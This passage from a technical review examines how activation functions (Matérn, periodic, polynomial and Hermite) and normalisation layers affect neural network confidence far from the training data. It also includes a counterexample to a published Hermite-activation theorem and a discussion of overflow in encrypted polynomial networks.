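In a classifier, all logits tend to zero far from the data, so the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. In a regression model, which predicts a number, this behaviour is a fault because the prediction returns to its average and the error bars shrink to nothing. With several inputs and Gaussian weights, the decay is much slower. The share of units whose pre-activation falls in the active range at distance $R$ is proportional to $1/R$, and the variance falls at the same rate.

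Meronen and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. It also concerns predictions averaged over all plausible weights, and they approximated this average with Monte Carlo dropout. The arguments about strips and biases still apply to a single trained network of finite width.

An image experiment added one hidden layer to a pretrained network and compared ReLU with Matérn activations in that layer, keeping everything else the same. The networks were trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on all ten. Both versions were 97% accurate on the known classes. The variance across dropout samples did not separate known from unknown classes with ReLU, but it did with Matérn activations, and more clearly for smaller $\nu$. On simulated radar signals from 100 emitters, the two activations were again about equally accurate (59.3% and 59.5%),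 and the Matérn network's uncertainty distinguished unknown emitters better. The unfamiliar inputs in both tests were of ordinary size, so the theory about distant inputs motivates these tests but does not directly apply to them.

### Periodic activations

The envelope disappears if the activation repeats forever. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, used $\sqrt2 \sin(t)$ with biases spread uniformly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Averaging over the bias gives

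$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[2\sin(wx + b)\sin(wx' + b)\big] = \cos\big(w(x - x')\big),$$

which depends only on $x - x'$. The distribution of the weights then determines the kernel, as the table shows for a single input.

| Activation | Distribution of input weights | Limiting prior | Prior variance far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn | ±1 | Matérn inside a Gaussian envelope | tends to 0 |
| Gaussian | ±1 | squared exponential inside a Gaussian envelope | tends to 0 |
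| Sine | Gaussian | squared exponential | constant |
| Sine | Student-t, $2\nu$ degrees of freedom | Matérn | constant |
| Triangle wave | Student-t, $2\nu$ degrees of freedom | approximately Matérn | constant |

Because the variance is constant, networks drawn from the model disagree about distant inputs. Their average prediction is uniform, but individual networks can still be confident. If the gap between two classes has a standard deviation of 2, about 27% of the sampled networks are more than 90% confident far from the data, with half of them predicting each class.

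The guarantee fails for a single trained network with sine activations. Along any ray, the outputs of a finite layer of sine units are almost periodic, meaning that for any tolerance there are arbitrarily large shifts that return all the units to within that tolerance of their earlier values. The later layers are continuous, so the logits also return close to their earlier values. If the network gives a training image a confidence of 0.99, its confidence comes arbitrarily close to 0.99 infinitely often, at ever greater distances along every line through that image. Only infinite width or averaging over weights removes this recurrence.

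In 2021, Meronen and colleagues found that Bayesian networks with only 30 periodic units became uncertain away from a two-dimensional training set, as the theory predicts for infinitely wide networks. When they rotated handwritten digits at test time, accuracy fell equally for all activations, but the ReLU network remained overconfident while the local and periodic networks became less confident.

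The image results are less clear-cut. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave more uncertain predictions on CIFAR-100 and on house numbers than on familiar images, but ReLU networks also did this to some extent. The ReLU network's predictions had higher variance on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers, although CIFAR-100 is more similar to the training data. The local Matérn network's predictions had low variance on every dataset.

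*Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) trains the activation so that a finite Bayesian network matches a chosen Gaussian process. The matching covers only a limited range of inputs, and outside it the network may become too confident or too uncertain. The paper proposes trainable periodic activations to extend this range.

### Why these units are hard to train

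Each unit in a radial basis function network has a centre with as many coordinates as the input, and covering the data takes many units. Zhao and Griffin give this as the reason deep networks rarely use such units. Applying a tent or Gaussian function to a weighted sum avoids the extra parameters, but the unit can stop learning. If every training example puts a unit's pre-activation outside the tent, the gradients for its weights and for $\delta$ are zero, and the unit keeps outputting zero on those examples unless changes in earlier layers move its pre-activation back inside the tent.

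The scale of the pre-activations is therefore critical. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a tent with $\delta = 1$ passes a gradient for 68% of examples. If the standard deviation is 10, the tent passes a gradient for only 8%. A ReLU unit passes a gradient for half the examples in both cases. To keep pre-activations in range, Rozsa and Boult rely on batch normalisation, which rescales them during training, as do Zhao and Griffin. Rozsa and Boult also start every tent at $\delta = 1$ and never let $\delta$ fall below 0.05.

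Tents also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. In Rozsa and Boult's larger CIFAR-10 network, test accuracy was 95.6% with ReLU and between 85.3% and 87.9% with tents, depending on how strongly training penalised wide tents. Rozsa and Boult trained the ReLU and tent versions with different algorithms, so the activation may not explain the whole difference.

Matérn units output almost zero for most pre-activations, but Meronen and colleagues found that a suitable learning rate was usually enough to train them. They had trouble only with $\nu = 1/2$, where the activation jumps at zero. Periodic units were harder to train and to average over. The stationary prior depends on a uniform spread of biases, but the two fast approximations used in the larger experiments often misjudged the uncertainty in the biases. Meronen and colleagues compensated by using a relatively large number of hidden units.

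## Polynomial activations and the Hermite theorem

Unlike local activations, any non-constant polynomial of finite degree is unbounded, and networks that use one become fully confident far from the training data, usually sooner than ReLU networks do. A theorem in *Generating Accurate Pseudo-labels in Semi-Supervised Learning and Avoiding Overconfident Predictions* (Lokhande, Tasneeyapant and colleagues, 2019) is false as stated. According to the theorem, a network whose activation is an infinite series of polynomials gives nearly uniform predictions on every input of large enough norm. A corrected version holds, but with random weights, each added hidden unit halves the share of inputs it covers.

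### How fast finite polynomials grow

Take a network with one hidden layer and an activation of degree $d$ with leading coefficient $a$. At the point $\alpha u$ on a ray, hidden unit $j$ has pre-activation $\alpha s_j + c_j$, where $s_j = w_j^\top u$ and $c_j$ is its bias. The gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is then

$$z_k(\alpha u) - z_l(\alpha u) = a\,\alpha^d \sum_j (W_{kj} - W_{lj})\,s_j^{\,d} + \text{lower powers of } \alpha.$$

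Unless the sum is zero, the gap grows like $\alpha^d$. Extra layers multiply the degrees. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim, 2025) proves by induction that a network with $L$ layers of degree-$d$ activations is a polynomial of degree at most $d^L$ in its inputs, so ten layers of cubic activations can produce a polynomial of degree 59,049.

The argument for high confidence far from the data is simpler than the one for ReLU, because each logit is a single polynomial on the whole input space and there are no regions to track. Along any ray, every logit gap is a polynomial in $\alpha$, so it is either constant or tends to plus or minus infinity. A gap is constant along the ray through $u$ only if every part of it that depends on $\alpha$ vanishes at $u$. Unless the gap is the same number on all inputs, this happens only for a set of directions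 with zero volume. So if no two classes have logits that differ by a fixed constant everywhere, then in almost every direction one class's logit eventually exceeds all the others by an amount that grows without bound, and confidence tends to 1.

The table shows the value of $\alpha$ at which a two-class network reaches 99.9% confidence if its logit gap is 0.1 at $\alpha = 1$ and grows like a pure power of $\alpha$.

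| Growth of the gap | Example | Scale $\alpha$ for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | ReLU, any depth | 69 |
| $\alpha^2$ | one layer of squares | 8.3 |
| $\alpha^3$ | one layer of cubes | 4.1 |
| $\alpha^4$ | one layer of degree 4 | 2.9 |
| $\alpha^{16}$ | two layers of degree 4 | 1.3 |

A polynomial with a tiny leading coefficient can stay smaller than a ReLU network's output up to some distance, beyond which its higher degree makes it larger. The degree also affects which class the network predicts. If the total degree is even, the leading term is the same at $u$ and $-u$, so the network ends up predicting the same class with near certainty in opposite directions. If it is odd, the leading term changes sign, and in a two-class network the predicted class changes too.

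Networks can also get polynomial growth by multiplying the outputs of layers together. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2022) studies networks that feed the input into $N$ separate ReLU layers and multiply their outputs entry by entry. The analysis covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, for which training is equivalent to a form of kernel regression. The paper proves that the output along a ray beyond the data follows a function of degree at most $N$, whereas ordinary ReLU networks extrapolate linearly.

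Their formula has no biases, and this permits a stronger conclusion with no assumption about training at all. Scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales each of the $N$ factors by $\alpha$, so

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha^N f(x)$$

for any weights and any width. Wherever the output isn't zero, it grows exactly like the $N$-th power. If a classifier computed its logits this way, its logit gaps would do the same.

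Wu, Zhu and colleagues regard this growth as an advantage because it lets a network continue a curve that a ReLU network could only continue as a straight line. They also state that a degree-2 network trained on a dataset containing the unit vectors and their negatives recovers any quadratic target $x^\top \beta x$ exactly. This cannot hold for every target, because the functions $2x_1x_2$ and $0$ agree at all four points $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, so a network trained on those points alone cannot recover both. The theorem needs either more training points or a restriction on $\beta$.

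*Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of multiplicative networks, repeats the extrapolation result and leaves networks with polynomial activation functions to future work. The degree argument already shows how quickly the outputs of such networks can grow. It does not show how large a leading coefficient training produces, and therefore how far from the training data the growth starts to matter.

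### What the Hermite theorem states

The Hermite polynomials are a standard family with one member for each degree:

$$He_0(t) = 1,\quad He_1(t) = t,\quad He_2(t) = t^2 - 1,\quad He_3(t) = t^3 - 3t,\;\dots$$

If $t$ follows a standard normal distribution, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials in $t$ averages to zero. This makes them convenient for analysing networks whose pre-activations are roughly normal.

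Lokhande and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{kj}\,\sigma(w_j^\top x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} c_i\, h_i(t),$$

where $h_i$ is a rescaled Hermite polynomial of degree $i$. They assume that

- the coefficients are $c_i = (-1)^i$, so they alternate between 1 and −1;
- the data are mean-normalised, meaning shifted so that they average to zero;
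- a softmax turns the $K$ logits into probabilities.

Let $w_J$ be the weight vector of the unit with the smallest pre-activation at $x$, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_j \lvert W_{kj} - W_{lj}\rvert$ over all pairs of classes. According to the theorem, if

$$\lVert x\rVert \ge \frac{1}{\lVert w_J\rVert}\,\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)},$$

then every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$. The condition has the same form as the one Hein and colleagues proved for radial basis function networks, but with the norm of the input in place of the distance to the nearest training point.

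The growth argument above requires a finite degree, so it does not apply to an infinite series, which may not grow at all. Functions as different as tanh, ReLU and a Gaussian all have Hermite series, so how such an activation behaves far from zero depends entirely on its coefficients. For ReLU, the coefficients shrink roughly like $i^{-5/4}$ when the polynomials are scaled to have a mean square of 1 (*How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, 2024). The theorem's coefficients do not shrink, and the proof depends on their sum.

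### Following the proof

The proof starts by replacing the series with a single exponential. The tool for this is the generating function of the Hermite polynomials, which *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) gives in an equivalent form:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \frac{s^i}{i!}\,He_i(t) = e^{\,st - s^2/2}.$$

Setting $s = -1$ gives

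$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^i}{i!}\,He_i(t) = e^{-t - 1/2}.$$

This identity divides the $i$-th polynomial by $i!$, but Lokhande and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{i!}$, so their coefficients would have to be $(-1)^i/\sqrt{i!}$ to produce the exponential. The mismatch is more than a constant factor. For standard normal $t$, the function $e^{-t-1/2}$ has a mean square of $e$ (about 2.72). With their scaling and coefficients of $\pm1$, the series cut off at degree $n$ has a mean square of $n + 1$, which grows without bound as $n$ increases. Changing the coefficients repairs this step, so the rest of the proof is worth following with $\sigma(t) = e^{-t-1/2}$.

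Let $m$ be the smallest pre-activation at $x$, so that $w_j^\top x \ge m$ for every unit. No unit's output then exceeds $e^{-m-1/2}$, and each logit gap has size at most

$$\sum_j \lvert W_{kj} - W_{lj}\rvert\, e^{-w_j^\top x - 1/2} \;\le\; A\,e^{-m}.$$

If $m \ge \ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}$, the right-hand side is at most $\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)$. Gaps this small keep every probability within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$, by the same softmax calculation as in the radial basis theorem. The argument is sound up to this point.

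The mistake is in the step from the pre-activation to the norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $m = w_J^\top x \le \lVert w_J\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, so a large $m$ implies a large $\lVert x\rVert$. The theorem's condition on the norm comes from this implication. But the theorem uses the converse, assuming a large norm and requiring a large positive $m$. The converse is false because an input can have any norm while its pre-activations are negative. As $t \to -\infty$, $e^{-t-1/2}$ grows faster than any polynomial.

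Mean-normalising the data does not fix the argument. The theorem's units have no biases, so if the inputs average to zero, each unit's pre-activation does too. Unless a unit's pre-activation is zero on every input, it must therefore be negative on some of them. And if an input $x$ makes all the pre-activations large and positive, $-x$ has the same norm and makes them all large and negative.

### A counterexample with one unit

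The smallest possible network contradicts the theorem. It has one input, two classes, one hidden unit with weight 1, and output weights of 1 and −1, so the logit gap is $2e^{-x-1/2}$ and $A = 2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem implies probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 whenever $\lvert x\rvert$ is at least $\ln(2/\ln 1.02)$, or about 4.62.

The promised result holds at $x = 5$. At $x = -5$, the gap is about 180 and confidence is within $10^{-78}$ of 1. The last two columns of the table use only the terms of the corrected series up to degree 4.

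| Input $x$ | Gap, full series | Confidence | Gap, up to degree 4 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.610 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
| −1 | 3.30 | 0.964 | 3.17 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.502 | 19.2 | 0.999999995 |
| −5 | 180 | practically 1 | 112.5 | practically 1 |

The first five terms of the series approximate the exponential well near zero. At $x = 5$, however, they give near-certainty where the full series gives a tie, because a degree-4 polynomial grows without bound in both directions. The exponential itself stays bounded in one direction, but any practical implementation must truncate the series and so loses that bound.

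This network always prefers class 1, so it is a poor classifier, but one that can separate the classes does worse far from the data. Suppose the training data are at $x = 1$ for class 1 and $x = -1$ for class 2, and the network has two units with input weights −1 and 1. With opposite output weights, the logit gap is proportional to $e^{x} - e^{-x}$. If training brings the confidence on the data to 0.864, the level of the one-unit tanh network discussed earlier, then at $x = 3$ the gap is 15.8 and the confidence is 0.9999999, compared with 0.974 for the tanh network. Because the two input weights have opposite signs, one unit has a negative pre-activation at every nonzero $x$, so no input, however large, meets the condition that the proof requires.

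### What does hold

The sound part of the proof gives a correct theorem. With $\sigma(t) = e^{-t-1/2}$ and no output biases, every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ at any input where

$$\min_j\, w_j^\top x \;\ge\; \ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)} - \frac12.$$

The last term comes from keeping the factor $e^{-1/2}$, which the original bound omits. The inputs that satisfy the condition lie in an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. Along rays in the interior of the corresponding cone, where every $w_j^\top u$ is positive, predictions become uniform.

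Such inputs are rare. If the weights of $N$ units are independent and symmetric around zero, each pre-activation is positive with probability one half, so all of them are positive with probability $2^{-N}$, or about one in a thousand for ten units and one in a billion for thirty. Often no direction makes them all positive. With two inputs and ten randomly oriented units, only about 2% of networks have such a direction. Training changes the weights, but a network that must separate classes on opposite sides of the origin benefits from keeping units that face both ways.

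Outside the cone, the unit with the most negative pre-activation dominates. Its output grows exponentially with distance, and so does the gap between any two logits that weight it differently. With ReLU, the gaps grow only linearly. In nearly all directions, the theorem's activation therefore makes a network's confidence approach certainty sooner than ReLU or any finite polynomial would.

A Hermite series with different coefficients could return to zero on both sides, because a Gaussian also has a Hermite series. The activation would then be local, with the same strips and bias effects as local activations in ordinary networks.

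Lokhande and colleagues last revised the paper on 31 March 2020. No correction or published reply seems to exist.

### The experiments used a different activation

Most of the paper's experiments concern semi-supervised learning, where a network assigns labels to unlabelled examples and then trains on them. These networks differ from the one in the theorem. Their Hermite activations mostly stop at degree 4, training adjusts the coefficients instead of leaving them at $\pm1$, and Lokhande and colleagues add a softsign to keep training stable.

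The softsign matters most for confidence. Its output lies between −1 and 1, so combining it with a polynomial, in either order, gives a bounded unit that levels off at both ends. If the last hidden layer consists of such units and no connection bypasses them, the network has a confidence ceiling. This holds for any polynomial, whatever its Hermite coefficients. The units generally level off at non-zero values, so the predictions need not approach $1/K$.

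Lokhande and colleagues say that their experiments support the theorem, but they do not report measuring confidence far from the training data. A lemma elsewhere in the paper covers finite degrees, but its bound grows like the $d$-th power, so it does not limit confidence there either.

Later work has shown that large networks can train on Hermite activations without a softsign. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim use

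$$F(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{a_k}{k!}\,He_k(t),$$

with coefficients that training adjusts. They start from $a_k = 1$ for $k \ge 1$ and $a_0 = \sqrt{1 - 1/n!}$, which gives the activation and its derivative the same mean square on standard normal inputs. Signals and gradients then keep a steady size from layer to layer at the start of training. With infinitely many terms this starting activation would be $e^{\,t - 1/2}$, the mirror image of the function in the Hermite theorem.

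With a degree-3 polynomial activation, the image classifier ConvNeXt-T reached 82.22% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.06% with GELU. The language model GPT-2 had a validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 18.8 with the polynomial and 19.3 with GELU. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 81.98% with the activation clamped and 82.34% without the clamp. Both architectures normalise the signal inside every block, which helps to keep the polynomial's inputs moderate.

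These results are for data similar to the training data. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim note that the derivative of their Hermite activation is unbounded, and they rely on the initial coefficients to control it. This cannot limit the activation on an input ten times larger than usual. With the initial coefficients and $n = 3$, the activation is about 1.6 times $t$ at $t = 1$, roughly 22 times $t$ at $t = 10$ and more than 1,700 times $t$ at $t = 100$.

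They use the word "polynomial" broadly enough to include two other families. Their Fourier activations are finite sums of sines and cosines and therefore bounded. Their tropical activations take the maximum of several straight lines,

$$F(t) = \frac{\sqrt2}{n}\,\max_{0 \le k \le n}\,(a_k + kt),$$

which makes them piecewise linear relatives of ReLU. On ImageNet the three families scored 82.22% (Hermite), 82.17% (tropical) and 81.64% (Fourier). Test accuracy barely distinguishes an activation that grows like a cube from one that grows linearly or one that doesn't grow at all.

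### Escaping activations

Most practical experience with polynomial activations comes from cryptography. A hospital might want a company's network to classify a scan without showing the company the scan. Methods for computing on encrypted data handle additions and multiplications efficiently, but ReLU requires a comparison, which is slow. Replacing every ReLU with a polynomial removes the comparisons. *Sisyphus* (Garimella, Jha and Reagen, 2021) reports that using $t^2$ in place of ReLU can cut the time a user waits by a factor of up to 2,843.

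The usual approach is to choose a polynomial that resembles ReLU on some interval. On the interval from −5 to 5, the quadratic with the smallest worst-case error is

$$\frac{t^2}{10} + \frac{t}{2} + \frac{5}{16},$$

which is never wrong by more than 0.31. At $t = 50$ it gives 275 instead of 50, and at $t = -50$ it gives 225 instead of 0. Fitting the interval from −50 to 50 instead would fix both values approximately, but the worst-case error inside the interval would be ten times larger, at 3.1.

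In a deep network, a value that leaves the interval in one layer makes the next layer's inputs larger still, which Garimella and colleagues call the escaping activation problem. For example, if each layer only squared its input, after seven layers a value of 2 would exceed the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent.

They tried several ways of replacing all the ReLUs in standard image classifiers. In one, they took a trained network and replaced its ReLUs with the best polynomial of degree 2 to 9 that an automated search found. In another, called QuaIL, they used $t^2$ and trained the new network one layer at a time to imitate the outputs of a ReLU network. A refinement of QuaIL also rescaled each layer's pre-activations by their minimum and maximum. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting outputs that overflowed as wrong. A dash means that training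 diverged.

| Network | ReLU | Polynomial swapped in | QuaIL | QuaIL with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.5% | 1.3% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| VGG11 | 90.5% | 8.5% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.8% | 13.3% | – | 82.3% |
| ResNet18 | 93.2% | 13.6% | – | 83.6% |
| ResNet32 | 91.7% | 90.5% | – | 56.9% |

The polynomials that replaced the original activations failed on ordinary test images. In AlexNet, accuracy was 71.1% on the images that did not overflow and 1.3% overall, so about 98% of the test images overflowed. A polynomial network can therefore overflow even on inputs similar to its training data. Depth alone does not explain the failures, since the 32-layer ResNet lost only about one percentage point of accuracy from the swap, while the 18-layer ResNet's accuracy collapsed.

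Rescaling made training stable for every network. It used the true minimum and maximum during training but stored averages of them at inference, where some values again left the intended range. When Garimella and colleagues used the true minimum and maximum at inference for a ResNet18, the activations stayed about as small as in the ReLU network. But finding a true maximum requires comparisons, which the polynomials were meant to avoid.

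Overflow is easy to detect because the network returns no valid probabilities. A value that grows very large without overflowing is more dangerous for a user who relies on the network's confidence, because it can produce an enormous logit gap and a confidence that rounds to 1.

### Keeping the inputs in range

Two years later, Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, got much deeper polynomial networks to work. They first examined a failure in a three-layer network with a degree-4 polynomial fitted between −5 and 5, whose weights became undefined within about three epochs. Three steps before that happened, some inputs were outside the interval, but the outputs still looked like ReLU's. At the next step, a single value in the first layer went too far outside the interval, the later layers amplified it,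 and the last activation produced an output of about −2,000. The resulting gradient ruined the weights.

Their remedy, PILLAR, adds a penalty to the training loss for each activation input $t$:

$$\Big(\frac{t}{\lambda}\Big)^{\gamma},$$

where $\lambda$ marks the edge of the desired range and $\gamma$ is usually 10. The penalty is 0.001 halfway to the edge, 1 at the edge, 58 at one and a half times that distance and 1,024 at twice the distance. A clip also cuts off any input that leaves the range during training, so that the network survives the early epochs before the penalty has taken effect. Batch normalisation helps as well.

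With PILLAR, a 110-layer ResNet was 91.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% with ReLU. A 50-layer ResNet was 77.7% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.8%. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) uses the same penalty and clip.

Both methods remove the clip after training. If it stayed, each activation would be a polynomial of a bounded input and therefore bounded, which would limit the network's confidence. Without the clip, only the learned weights keep values in range, and they were trained to do so on the training data. The penalty gives no protection against an input that drives the pre-activations to values not reached in training, although Diaa and colleagues leave some margin for error by setting the penalty's range slightly inside the interval on which the polynomial is accurate.

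*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) points out that the most common way to choose the interval, recording the pre-activations on a sample of training data, offers no guarantee for other inputs and can greatly underestimate the true range. For ordinary networks, existing tools can instead compute the range by solving an optimisation problem. This requires limits on the inputs, since a ReLU network's pre-activations have no finite range over all possible inputs. For images, pixel values between 0 and 1 supply these limits, so the computed range also covers unfamiliar images.

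Another option is to change what happens outside the interval. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) discusses domain extension, which maps inputs from a wider range back towards the interval before the polynomial acts on them. An input that is too large then causes a limited error, as if it had been clipped, instead of runaway growth. The mapping must also be a polynomial to work on encrypted data, so it can imitate a clip only up to some larger limit, beyond which it grows without bound.

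## Normalising inputs and hidden layers

Polynomial networks need something to keep their values in range, and most other networks also normalise their inputs or hidden values. Several different operations are called normalisation, and some of them do not limit confidence far from the training data. The table shows what happens to an input $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows.

| Operation | Effect on $\alpha x$ | Bounds the logits? |
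|---|---|---|
| Subtract the training mean, divide by the training spread | keeps growing with $\alpha$ | no |
| Clip each feature to a fixed range | features stop at the ends of the range | yes |
| Scale each input to length 1 | the same point for every $\alpha$ | yes |
| Layer normalisation of a hidden layer | hidden values approach a limit set by the direction of $x$ | yes, unless a connection bypasses it |
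| Batch normalisation with stored statistics | hidden values keep growing | no |

### Normalising the input

Subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training spread is an affine map, so it is equivalent to changing the first layer's weights and biases. A ReLU network therefore remains piecewise affine and still becomes fully confident far from the training data. This normalisation can also move unfamiliar inputs farther out. If a corner pixel is black in almost all training images, with a spread of 0.01, a white pixel there is 100 units from the mean after normalisation.

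Clipping confines the input to a closed box, so any continuous network's confidence has a maximum there. That maximum can still be very high, as Hein and colleagues showed using noise images with valid pixel values. Clipping also leaves photographs of house numbers unchanged, because their pixels are already in range.

If each input is scaled to length 1, multiplying it by a factor $\alpha > 0$ has no effect, since $\alpha x/\lVert \alpha x\rVert = x/\lVert x\rVert$. Confidence is therefore constant along each ray from the origin, and a training image with a confidence of 0.99 keeps that confidence when multiplied by a million. On a path $x + \alpha n$ that adds more and more noise $n$ to an image $x$, the scaled input approaches $n/\lVert n\rVert$, which is pure noise, and training on images does not determine the prediction there.

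### The layer normalisation bound

Layer normalisation rescales a hidden vector $h$ using the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of its own $n$ features:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta_j.$$

Training sets the gains $\gamma_j$ and shifts $\beta_j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With gains of 1 and shifts of 0, the squares of the outputs sum to $nv/(v + \epsilon)$, so the output has length at most $\sqrt n$ for any $h$. RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, has the same bound.

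Suppose the logits are a weighted sum of these outputs, with weight vector $w_k$ and bias $b_k$ for class $k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$z_k - z_l \;\le\; \sqrt n\,\lVert w_k - w_l\rVert + b_k - b_l.$$

With 768 features, a common width for transformers, a weight difference of length 1 and equal biases, the gap between two logits can be as large as 27.7. For two classes, this allows a confidence within $10^{-12}$ of 1, so the bound does not limit confidence in practice. Guaranteeing a ceiling of 0.9 would require a weight difference of length at most 0.079. Training can also raise the ceiling by increasing the gains above 1, because each gain multiplies the corresponding component of the weight difference.

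For the same output weights, this bound is never lower than the one for tanh units, $\sum_j \lvert w_{kj} - w_{lj}\rvert$. The two are equal when all the weight differences have the same size, so in the earlier 512-unit example both are 51.2. They differ most when the two classes' weights differ for only one feature. A tanh unit's output never exceeds 1, but layer normalisation can raise one feature to $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 27.7 for 768 features.

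The two-unit ReLU network from earlier, whose confidence in class 1 approached 1 along the ray through $(2, 1)$, shows the effect. With only two features, layer normalisation outputs $(1, -1)$ if the first is larger and $(-1, 1)$ if the second is, so the logit gap is 0.3 or −0.3. Confidence is 0.574 on both sides of $\alpha = 1.5$, where the prediction switches from class 2 to class 1. Without normalisation, confidence reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

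### Only the direction remains

If ReLU layers precede the normalisation, their output along a ray eventually has the form $\alpha s + c$. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalised output tends to $\mathrm{LN}(s)$, provided the entries of $s$ are not all equal. This limit depends on the direction of $s$ but not its scale, and it can vary continuously with the direction of the ray. A tanh first layer retains only the sign of each pre-activation, so it has finitely many limits, each shared by a cone of input directions. Layer normalisation also converges more slowly, with an error that shrinks like $1/\alpha$, whereas a tanh unit saturates exponentially fast.

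This limit does not make chance-level confidence more likely. When the gains are 1 and the shifts are 0, the normalised vector has length $\sqrt n$ for both familiar and distant inputs, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so its length does not indicate how far an input is from the training data.

The position of the normalisation matters, as it does for tanh. Most transformers normalise the input to each block and then add the block's output to the unnormalised vector, so only the final normalisation, just before the logits, bounds the result. Each block adds a bounded amount to the input's initial representation $\alpha e$. When $\alpha$ is large, the final normalisation therefore returns approximately $\mathrm{LN}(e)$, and the blocks have almost no influence on the prediction.

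The final normalisation also changes how training increases confidence. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) proved in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that it prevents the loss from falling merely because the last hidden vector gets longer. Without it, cross-entropy pushes that vector to grow whenever the correct class has the largest logit. In transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters, they gradually replaced normalisation layers with fixed linear maps. When they also removed the final one, the logits grew rapidly unless a penalty held the hidden vector's scale near a target. Even with the final normalisation, training can still increase the logits by increasing the output weights and gains.

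Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly depends on the bound from normalisation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed this bound from a model the size of GPT-2 by replacing all 25 normalisation layers with fixed affine maps during fine-tuning, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. A language model's inputs come from a finite vocabulary, so nobody can scale them up indefinitely, but the same replacement in an image classifier could bring back full confidence far from the training data.

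### Why batch normalisation gives no bound

During training, batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance across a batch of examples. In a fully connected layer with a batch of 128, no normalised value can exceed $\sqrt{127}$, or about 11.3, before the gain and shift. At test time the network instead uses averages of these statistics stored during training. This makes the operation a fixed affine map, so a hidden value a thousand times larger than usual stays about a thousand times larger.

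Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) also remark, in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded on every input, while batch normalisation does so only on the training set. Their remedy, an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, is meant for networks without such a bound. They conclude that networks with layer normalisation "do not suffer from far-away arbitrarily high confidence". This is true under their definition of arbitrarily high confidence, which requires the probability to tend to exactly 1, but a network's confidence could still level off at $1 - 10^{-12}$.

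### What one layer normalisation guarantees at infinite width

The bound above depends on the learned weights, which could be very large. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, looked for a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training data. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs respond to small changes in the weights $\theta$:

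$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays constant during training. If gradient descent minimises the squared error until it converges, the prediction averaged over random initialisations is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $y$ their targets. The average prediction is thus a weighted sum of the kernel values between $x$ and the training points.

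The main theorems assume fully connected layers and an activation that is differentiable almost everywhere and satisfies $\sigma(\lambda t) = \lambda^p \sigma(t)$ for all $\lambda > 0$, with $p > 1/2$. ReLU satisfies this with $p = 1$. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the kernel matrix on the training data must also be positive.

Without layer normalisation, some finite training set makes the average prediction unbounded. With ReLU, the kernel between $\alpha x$ and a fixed training point grows linearly in $\alpha$. The proof uses training inputs that all lie at acute angles to one another, so the kernel grows with a positive coefficient for every training point. Ziomek and colleagues say that this condition rarely holds in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. Raw images are an exception. Their pixel values are never negative, so any two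 images that share a non-black pixel are at an acute angle. Subtracting the mean image removes this property.

With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, $\Theta(x, x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $Y$ the largest absolute target. The $N$ kernel values form a vector of length at most $C\sqrt N$, the targets form one of length at most $Y\sqrt N$, and the inverse matrix stretches a vector by at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$. Therefore

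$$\lvert\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\rvert \;\le\; \frac{C\,Y N}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

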